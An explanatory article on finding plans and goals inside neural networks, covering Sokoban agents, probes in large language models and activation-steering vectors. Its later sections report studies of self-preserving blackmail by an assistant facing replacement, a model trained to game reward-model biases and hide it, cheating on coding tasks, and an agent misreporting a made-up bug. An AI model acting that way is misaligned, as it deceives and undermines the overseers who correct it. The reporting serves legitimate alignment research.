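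Taufeeque and colleagues then showed in 2025 how the weights of one such network produce these paths. They found that they didn't need probes, because single channels already contain the plan. Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares. A "down" channel is active at the first two squares on the box's path, and a "right" channel is active at the next two. The network builds this pattern in five stages:

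1. **Starting.** Weights that respond to the picture of the level activate squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extending.** Other weights spread this activation one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are stronger than the weights for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. This stops the path and then spreads back along it, erasing the last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge.
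4. **Choosing.** If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.
5. **Acting.** Channels for the agent's own movement copy the box's path and add a route from the agent to the box. A final group of channels picks out the next move.

The researchers tested the pruning stage by changing activations directly. Where a plan had collapsed next to a square with negative activation, they made that activation positive. This saved the neighbouring part of the plan in 85.1% of cases in the channels that hold plans for the more distant future, but in only 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves, perhaps because negative activation also has other functions there. In one level, the change caused the network to plan a path straight through a wall.

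They also tested whether the network relies on these channels. They classed 59 of its 96 channels as path channels, and at every step they erased whatever those channels had stored from earlier steps. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

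### Is it a search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that a DRC network does not search in the sense of producing several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They looked for a value for each plan inside the network but did not find one. Also, the levels where extra time helped were not the ones where an A* search must explore the most positions.

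By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues had changed their view, and they now claim to have answered "in the affirmative" whether learned optimizers that act as agents exist. The choosing stage compares competing paths, and the strength of a path's activation works somewhat like an estimate of its value. They found similar channels and weights in four other separately trained networks, so the algorithm wasn't a fluke of one training run.

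The network seems to do much of what a search does. It evaluates alternatives, discards the ones that fail and settles on one that works. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is less clear that the network has one. The same activations serve as both the plan and its value, and at least one of the network's preferences isn't stored anywhere.

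That preference is for short routes. During training, the agent received a small penalty for every step, and it normally takes the shortest path. To find out why, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly finished paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer path. When they gave the shorter path a head start of one square, it chose that one instead. The network apparently commits to a path that connects early and strongly, and short paths normally connect first. A developer who wanted the agent to prefer scenic routes would find no stored preference to overwrite and would have to change how the search works.

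The search is also far from general-purpose. It copes with new layouts, and Bush and colleagues saw it form plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. But the task was always to get boxes onto targets. There is no sign that it could plan to keep the boxes apart or build a wall out of them, although both would use the same moves.

Wentworth expected developers to start retargeting while the search was only partly formed. In the Sokoban network, the weights for the choosing stage reached their final pattern after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps. If larger systems develop similarly, the search could be in place within the first 1% of training.

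### Editing a plan and editing a goal

A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a goal is what the plan is meant to achieve. A driver who tells a satnav to avoid the motorway changes its plan but still arrives at the same address, whereas entering a new address changes its goal. The two edits can look the same for the first few streets, so the way to tell them apart is to check where the car ends up, particularly if it has to find another route.

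Researchers can edit a Sokoban network's plans quite reliably. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, and edited the network's activations to make it take the long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels when the routes were for the agent, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% when the routes were for a box. Edits with random vectors succeeded in at most 34%.

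In these experiments, the researchers didn't try to change the agent's goal. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level, so the boxes still had to reach their targets. The researchers also had to repeat part of the edit at every step.

That repetition may have been necessary. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing a bad plan on their network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Their edits also tended to fail when they would have pushed a box into a position from which it could never reach a target. Attempts to send a box in a particular direction worked 49.3% of the time. When the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted any success, the figure was 82.5%. Many edits changed the network's route, but it kept working towards solving the level, as one would expect if the edits left its goal unchanged.

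In both of their papers, the edits worked less well the further the edited information was from the next move. The scores below count an edit as successful if the researchers could get the agent to take any alternative action that fitted the edit.

| What the researchers edited | What it represents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | The next move, repeated on every square | 99.7% |
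| Grid next-action channels | The next move, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | The paths that boxes will take | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | The path that the agent will take | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | The paths that boxes will take | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | The path that the agent will take | 20.7% |
| Next-box probe | Which box comes next | 15.1% |
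| Next-target probe | Which target comes next | 13.2% |

The agent-movement channels scored low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included moments when it was. The probes did worse than the channels because they also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The experiment in the table's last row appears to be the closest anyone has come to editing the network's targets, and it mostly failed. On average, rather than in the best of several attempts, the edits changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6% of cases. This may reflect the probe's limits more than the network's. The next-target probe scored only 54.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 86.4 for the box-direction probe. The researchers also changed the activations at only one square, so the rest of the board may still have contained the old plan.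 Even a successful edit would have changed only which target the agent dealt with first, which is part of its plan.

A better place to try is the eight channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified in 2025 as mostly marking the target squares. Someone could erase the activation at a real target, write it at an empty square, and see whether the agent pushed a box there. The published intervention scores don't include these channels. The researchers did erase these channels' stored contents along with those of the 29 other non-path channels, which produced the 10.5% drop. But the targets never move and are always visible, so the network could presumably restore its record of them at the next step.

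The edit might fail even if these channels are important. The network keeps track of targets in them, but it also starts its backward paths directly from the picture of the level. Changing only the channels could leave paths growing from the real targets, much as the maze network had other ways of finding the cheese.

If the edit succeeded, it would show that someone can change a search's destination by editing the network's internals, roughly as overwriting the goal did for the route planner on the grid. That would be real progress towards Wentworth's proposal. But like the cheese edit, it might only mislead the agent about where the targets are. To show that they had changed the kind of outcome the agent pursues, researchers would need to make it do something like moving every box off its target, by whatever route the level allowed. The network was never trained to plan for that, so it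 may not be able to.

Researchers can also edit the search itself. The network's plans fade as they get longer, so it fails on boards much larger than the ones it trained on. In one family of zigzag levels, it could solve boards up to 15 squares wide. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend its plans by 1.2, it solved boards up to 25 squares wide. Its goal stayed the same, but it could pursue that goal over longer distances. Larger increases made it erratic, and it got stuck on wrong paths.

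### Chess and larger networks

Sokoban is an unusually favourable case. The network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its memory has the same shape as the board, so a researcher can look at a channel and see a path. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the plan. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

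A search could be much harder to recognise in a larger network. Strong chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, and they often look for threats before moves. A network might likewise search through compressed concepts or constraints on the solution. *Searching for Search* points out that a test that looks for complete candidate plans would miss such a search, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the network doesn't search.

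The chess evidence is consistent with this but more limited. Taufeeque and colleagues cite *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) as evidence that very strong chess networks look a few steps ahead. Bush and colleagues note that it didn't investigate whether the network can plan more generally. Retargeting also requires more than looking ahead. A network could represent its next few moves accurately while everything it used to choose them was specific to winning at chess. A developer who wanted it to collect pawns would then face the same problem as with Stockfish.

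## Has anyone found a goal inside a large language model?

Researchers have found plans inside large language models, along with representations of the current task and of the models' expressed preferences. They have also found traces of an objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Retargeting would need a single internal setting that controls what a model pursues across conversations, and none of these results identifies one.

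### Goals that come from the prompt

The Sokoban network had the same task in every level, so researchers knew what goal to look for. A language model takes most of its goals from its prompt. The same model can be used to plan a wedding for one user and check a contract for errors for the next. In this sense, any user can already retarget a language model by writing a prompt. Prompting resembles the edit to the route planner on the grid, where the developer changed the destination but not the search.

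This makes a lasting goal harder to find. If a researcher finds a representation of "look for errors" while the model reads the contract, that representation may be gone when the next user asks about flowers. Some goals also belong to characters the model is writing. *Is Interpretability All We Need?*, an online essay, describes a language model as a simulator of the processes that produce text, most of which are human-like agents. Further training can make the model favour helpful agents, but a long, detailed prompt may still bring out another kind. If a user asks for a superhero script, the model's activations might represent a plan to destroy a city while it writes the villain's lines. That wouldn't show that the model has this goal in other conversations.

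The essay proposes something more modest than retargeting the search. Developers would build reliable detectors for bad characters and check whether each warning fits the task. A "supervillain" warning wouldn't matter if the model were writing a comic, but if it appeared while the model was helping to plan a disarmament conference, the developers would discard the text and start again. The detectors could give some false alarms but would have to miss very little. Someone would also have to watch the warnings, and a human monitor would make the model slower and more expensive.

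Researchers could plausibly look for a goal in three places. The model must represent its current task somehow, even if only for one conversation. Training also gives the model a default character, the assistant, whose aims might persist when the topic changes. And the model may have learned preferences about the world that influence it whatever task it is doing.

### The current task

Poetry is a convenient place to look for plans because a rhyming line has to end on a suitable word. In 2025, researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations at the line break represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". They then inserted other planned words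 in 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Other groups disagree about how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) covers 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and reports that steering changed both the planned rhyme and the words that led to it "across the board". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models. In all three, they could read the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced those activations with ones from another run, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them.

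Both results can be true, because steering shows that a model can follow an inserted plan, while Ma and Rui tested whether it uses the plan it already has. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* supports this reading. It counts a model as planning only if the same representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. By this strict standard, even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets, but steering them towards a planned word brings out some planning, and more in larger models.

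Over a single line, a planned word works somewhat like a goal, since the model finds new words to reach it. But it serves the larger task of writing the poem, so it is closer to the temporary goals set during a search than to the goal of the outermost call, which Wentworth wants to change.

A more general tool appeared in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model is ready to say at some point in its processing, whether or not it ever says them. It works in three steps:

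1. Take the activation vector h at one layer and calculate how a small change in each of its entries would affect the vectors at the last layer, for that token and all later ones. These effects form a matrix called the Jacobian.
2. Average this matrix over many tokens in 1,000 prompts. The average, J, keeps the effects that hold across contexts and loses those peculiar to one.
3. Multiply h by J, rescale the result, and convert it into a score for every word with W, the matrix the model uses to produce its own output. The scores are W · norm(Jh).

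This gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. To edit a concept, the researchers measure how far an activation points along the directions for two words, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. At the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken step, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a rhyme, replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

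The experiment that came closest to finding a goal gave a model a choice between two options, A and B. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it had last chosen A and that the outcome had made it happy or sad, then asked it to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words for repeating in the happy case and words for switching in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these representations, the model's choice flipped in both cases. The swap changed the model's strategy, but the task it served still came from the prompt.

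Gurnee and colleagues compare the representations that the lens finds to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe and reason about, unlike the brain activity that adjusts her posture.

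A workspace would be a good place to edit a goal, because a single change would reach many parts of the model. The researchers tested this by swapping one concept for another in several sentences. If they replaced "France" with "China", for instance, the model should name China's capital, language and continent. The model ranked the right answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly.

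However, some behaviour bypasses the workspace. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. Editing a goal might likewise change how the model describes its goal when asked, without changing how it does routine work.

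### The assistant

After its first stage of training, a model can continue almost any text. Further training teaches it to answer as the assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after this further training and found that, afterward, the assistant's reactions began to appear while the model was still processing the user's message. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain had gone, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the later model, but only words such as "pain" and "feels" in the earlier one.

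The assistant also seems to remain in the background when the model plays someone else. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. Just before its replies, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer", which didn't appear when the model answered as Claude. These findings suggest that the model has a persistent default character, but a character can have traits, such as a viewpoint, without having a goal.

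A blackmail test comes closer to showing a goal. In it, an email assistant faces replacement, much as in Anthropic's emotion study. The lens showed words such as "survival" and "leverage" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, but it also showed "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the representations that marked the scenario as artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. The share of runs in which it said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%.

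Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the edit exposed a harmful tendency that the model's awareness of the test had hidden. The edit seems to have changed what the model believed about its situation, much as the cheese edit misled the maze agent. In some of its reasoning, the model then treated the shutdown as a real threat, which would fit a goal of staying in operation. But one scenario can't show that the model steers towards this outcome elsewhere, and in the large majority of edited runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

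Researchers can check tools for finding goals more easily on a model whose objective they already know. Marks and colleagues built one in 2025. They taught a model that reward models, the systems that score its answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. They then tested whether teams with black-box or white-box access to the model could discover its objective.

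Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to this model as it began to answer three kinds of prompt. Some prompts asked about the model itself. Others, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, touched on one of the biases, and the rest, such as a multiplication problem, had nothing to do with either. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for all three kinds, but never in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older method that leaves out the correction J, showed neither word in the model with the objective.

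This is the best evidence so far of a goal inside a language model. The objective calls for different behaviour in different situations, and the lens detected something related to it even during simple arithmetic. But the researchers knew which words to look for. Most of the other words on the list were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor without that knowledge might have missed the relevant ones. The researchers also only read the representation. To show that it drives the behaviour, someone would have to remove it and see whether the chocolate disappeared from the recipes. If the same edit also stopped the bottled water, that would suggest that the two habits share a goal.

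In a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks, by contrast, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests, but no such words on other prompts. This looks more like a disposition tied to one type of work. The words already appeared after the model had been trained on documents describing such cheating, before it had practised any. A word in the lens may therefore reflect the documents a model was trained on as well as what it is going to do.

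Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change the assistant by retraining it indirectly. They took partly finished tasks from 10,000 prompts and, at some point in each, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on what it was doing. They trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for its models, but never trained it on the rest of the task. They did not ask it to reflect in the tests that followed.

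One test placed the model in 27 long tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had made one up, then asked for a progress report. The model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is a full admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real. In a second test, of 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. When the researchers removed the representations of words such as "ethical" and "honestly" that had become more active, the first score rose to 0.22 and the second to 0.23.

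The training therefore changed the model's behaviour at least partly through representations the researchers could identify. It made the model more honest across many tasks, which is a change of trait. It might also have changed the model's goal, if the model now works to keep users accurately informed, but in the tests the model only had to give a report or an answer.

### Learned preferences

A person's choices can reveal stable preferences even if she never states them. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), researchers mainly from the Center for AI Safety looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

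They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. A model's answers vary, so they gave each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these to the choices. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1, a gift of $10 has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. Then the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

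The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences formed a contradictory cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of cases. Probes could predict the utilities from the activations, more accurately in larger models. These results make it unlikely that the answers are random. But a consistent set of answers isn't necessarily a goal, because a film critic can rank 500 films without doing anything to get more of the good ones made.

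Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the utilities guide other decisions. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The two kinds of answer often agree, then, but the model still only has to name a painting. However, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it may deny such a preference when asked directly. It is hard to say which answer reflects what the model would pursue.

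The researchers also rewrote a model's preferences. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the choices of a simulated citizen assembly, whose members were played by language models with profiles drawn from US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. It named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open questions before the training and 30.0% afterwards, so the old preferences had little influence on its free answers and the new ones had slightly less.

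Mazeika and colleagues present this as a way to reshape the preferences behind a model's behaviour, but their method is ordinary retraining on answers, and they leave interventions on the model's internal representations to future work. They have shown only that they found and changed a disposition to answer in a certain way. That disposition could be the visible part of a goal, but testing this would require a task in which the model could act on its preferences and had to get around obstacles to do so.

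A smaller experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a model can have a preference that doesn't control what it writes. They found questions on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and wrote the first few words of its answer so that it chose the option it liked less. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, a sign that the model still represented some kind of objection. Yet in 88% of cases, it went on to argue for the option they had chosen. When they instead started its answer with a factual error or a choice that plainly didn't suit the person in question, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

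### How much developers need to understand

A complete account of how a large language model works may be out of reach. Researchers couldn't interpret every channel even in the tiny Sokoban network. The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that have a one-token name, and some of its lists make no sense to researchers using it. The part of the activations it describes accounts for at most 10% of their variation. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so a list with "user", "company" and "protect" doesn't show who is protecting whom. A developer would need to know that before calling the list a goal.

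Goodfire replies that useful edits don't require complete understanding. The company says that current tools can detect and shape broad traits such as helpfulness, verbosity and caution relatively easily, and that it can work up from there to more complex behaviour. It also says that its methods mostly control which simple behaviours a model learns or unlearns, and that producing or removing arbitrary complex behaviours is a long-term aim.

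The experiments on Claude partly support this reply. The researchers could exchange France for China without knowing how the model stores the names of capitals, and they could see immediately when the exchange had failed. Similarly, a developer who wants a less verbose model can check an edit by counting words. It is much harder to check whether an edit has replaced a goal that the model was trained to hide. Partial understanding is least helpful in that case, because a representation that the tools missed could preserve the old goal without showing up in the tests.

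## How far can activation steering change what a model pursues?

Activation steering can change a language model's tone, many of its traits and some of its decisions about how to do a task. Nobody seems to have shown that it can give a model a new goal. Results also vary widely between behaviours, and a vector that works well in one direction may do nothing useful when reversed.

### From examples to a vector

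Suppose a developer wants a model to use more emojis. The standard method has three steps:

1. Collect some answers that contain emojis and some that don't.
2. Run both sets through the model, save the activations at one layer, and average them within each set. The steering vector v is the emoji average minus the plain average.
3. While the model answers new questions, replace each activation h at that layer with h' = h + αv.

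The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the emoji answers average (2, 1) and the plain answers average (0, 1), then v = (2, 0). On a new question, the model computes h = (0.5, 1.2). With α = 1, steering changes h to (2.5, 1.2), beyond the average emoji answer. With α = −1, steering changes h to (−1.5, 1.2), beyond the average plain answer. The second entry stays at 1.2 because the two sets have the same average there.

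The same vector can therefore steer a model in either direction. If v separated honest answers from dishonest ones, a developer could add it to make a model more honest, and someone else could subtract it (sign inversion) to make the model less honest.

But adding and subtracting a vector may not have opposite effects on behaviour, because later layers still process the changed activations. Suppose a later part of the network responds only to the amount by which the first entry exceeds 1. Its response is 0 without steering, 1.5 with α = 1, and still 0 with α = −1, even though subtracting the vector changes the activations as much as adding it does. Only experiments can show whether a vector works equally well in both directions.

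### The main variants

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, one of the main forms of steering, in 2023. It builds vectors from contrasting prompts. Rimsky and colleagues published another, contrastive activation addition (CAA), in 2024. CAA averages the differences in activations over many pairs of examples, such as the same question with two opposite answers.

Also in 2024, Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping learned features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. To clamp a feature, an operator fixes its weight in that sum at a chosen value, whatever the input. The operator doesn't need examples of the behaviour in advance, but someone has to work out what each feature represents.

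A gentler version multiplies a feature's activation instead of setting it to a fixed value. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula a' = a(1 + m), where m = −1 removes the feature and m = 1 doubles it. In one example, an image model misclassified a melanoma because the word "regular" was overlaid on the picture, and removing a feature that responded to text corrected the error. All eight participants in the study fixed both of the faulty models they were given, although one hadn't identified what was wrong with one model. This fits Goodfire's claim that useful edits don't require complete understanding.

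### What gets into the vector

Accidental differences between the two sets of examples end up in the vector too. If the emoji answers were also more cheerful, and cheerfulness raised the second entry, the averages might be (2, 1) and (0, 0.4). Then v would be (2, 0.6), and adding it would also make the model more cheerful.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues deliberately created this problem in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). They built vectors for ten concepts, first from examples on a normal mix of topics, then from examples drawn about 90% from one group of topics. With the skewed examples, the score of a simple averaging method fell by 46%. The team's own method, which compares the target concept with many others and discards the parts of the vector that vary just as much for them, kept 88% of its score.

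Steering success also depends on which activations are saved. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues steered three models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning dogs or using emojis. They compared steering vectors built from activations in finished answers with vectors built from activations at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour. Vectors from finished answers succeeded 19.8% of the time on average, compared with 47.6% for vectors from the end of the prompt. Activations from a sentence that broke off just before the word "dog" worked even better in all three models when the prompt also contained an instruction and some examples.

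Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works through representations of what the model is about to do. If they are right, the standard method may be better suited to changing the model's next action than its goal, since agents with different goals can take the same next action. To find a vector for a goal, researchers would probably need examples that show the same behaviour and differ only in the goal behind it. Such examples are much harder to collect than answers with and without emojis.

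### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor and control a model's character. Their method starts with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and the model under study answers questions with each kind of instruction. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers drop those that don't fit. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of answers that remain. Chen and colleagues used these vectors to change three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up).

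Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, applied this method to 36 writing preferences in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It worked well for bullet points, capital letters and a formal or informal tone, but badly for rhymes, screenplays and the third person. This isn't surprising, since v is the same at every token. The preferences it handled well mostly affect the whole text in the same way, while a rhyme depends on particular words in particular places.

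Many vectors also had less effect when the model wrote emails and summaries than when it answered short general questions, although steering towards the style of a tweet worked better on the writing tasks. When the researchers combined up to four vectors, each preference showed less clearly with every vector they added. This is a problem for building a complete character out of separate traits, and presumably for building a goal that way.

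It is also hard to tell in advance which vectors will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours and finds no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two sets of activations are and how well the vector steers. Even a vector that works on average can fail on particular inputs. If steering raises the score on one question by 3 and lowers it on another by 1, the average gain is 1, but one of the two questions has moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* therefore measures both the average effect and the share of inputs that steering pushes in the wrong direction.

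### Steering compared with prompting and training

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the alternatives on two Gemma models, using sets of 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any criterion gets 0, even if it talks about the bridge constantly but ignores the question.

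Prompting worked best, followed by retraining, and most forms of steering did much worse. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than simple differences between average activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this, reporting that such features come close to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes less compute, when labelled examples guide the choice of feature. The features may therefore have done poorly earlier partly because researchers hadn't found the right ones.

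Xenos and colleagues extended the comparison to traits. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B. The concept scores run from 0 to 2, and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | Concepts | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Short prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| CAA | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| The team's method | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

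Prompting still worked better for concepts, but steering worked better for truthfulness, personality and emotion. This may be because a model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, whereas an instruction to be truthful doesn't identify which of its beliefs are false. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned the steering methods for each concept and used only a short, simple prompt. Even so, steering seems to work better on traits than on topics.

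None of these scores measures a goal. The truthfulness score is the hardest to classify, since a model might give more true answers because it aims to inform people or only because it has become more cautious.

### The cost of pushing harder

Weak steering may have no effect, and strong steering can ruin the model's output. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured the usable range between these extremes. He used CAA on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and steered seven behaviours up and down, for a total of 56 combinations. For each one, he looked for the steering strength α that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount on tests of general knowledge, science and common sense. He then repeated the measurements on new questions.

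| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable α | Still successful on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The change in behaviour carried over to new questions in most cases, but steering often failed the test for staying within the limit on lost accuracy. Raj required statistical confidence that each loss was within the limit, so some failures at the 1-point limit may be due to too few questions rather than real damage.

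The steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. But it also did harm that the three tests missed. With the settings for a 3-point loss, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average, though the sample was only 64 problems and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and stronger steering increased this damage.

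One remedy is to adjust the steering strength, α, as the model runs. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which uses steering to give agents know-how for their tasks, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the vector and picks the largest α that keeps the difference below a limit. This limits the change to each token, but many small changes can still add up over a long task.

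Some of Raj's seven behaviours sound like goals, such as corrigibility and "survival instinct", a preference for answers in which the model continues to operate. However, he tested these only with questions that offer two answers. His open-ended tests, in which the models wrote full answers, cover only sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. A steered model that picks the survival answer more often has not necessarily started trying to survive, and the same caution applies to the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured.

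### Up and down

Those open-ended tests most directly check whether a vector works equally well in both directions. A language model scored the behaviour from 0 to 4 without being told which answers came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up | Effect of steering down | Effect of steering up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | −0.94 | +0.48 |
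| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | −0.37 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 | about +0.22 | about +0.22 |

Steering changed only sycophancy in both directions as intended, and it reduced sycophancy about twice as much as it increased it. It could lower refusal but not raise it. Hallucination increased whichever direction Raj steered, perhaps because any disturbance makes a model less accurate.

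The formula is symmetric, but the behaviour often isn't, and the asymmetry doesn't consistently favour good uses. The sycophancy result would suit a developer, while the other two would suit someone who wanted a model to refuse less or make more things up. The numbers are rough because they come from 24 prompts per behaviour and Raj didn't check the scores against human judgements. He also chose α separately for each direction, so the table compares what each direction achieved within the accuracy limit, not the effects of equal values of α.

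In his two-choice tests, the gap was sometimes even larger. For each of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, he built one sycophancy vector from questions about language-processing research and another from questions about politics, then tested each vector on the same kind of question. Steering down worked better than steering up in five of the six comparisons. On the research questions, steering down lowered Llama 3.1's average probability of a sycophantic answer by 26.4 points, while steering up raised it by only 2.3.

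When steering changes a behavior more in one direction than the other, part of the gap can come from the model's starting point. Suppose a model has an 84% chance of agreeing with the user, or odds of 5.25 to 1. Steering that multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72) raises the chance to 93%, a gain of 9 points. Equally strong steering in the other direction divides the odds by e and lowers the chance to 66%, a drop of 18 points. For the same reason, a model that already behaves well has more room to get worse than to improve.

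*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) applied ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge and measured how often two models sided with a user's opinion on philosophical questions. On average, three critical roles reduced this sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built CAA vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen still gave the right answer on all 16 factual claims tested, which suggests that it hadn't simply started to contradict everyone.

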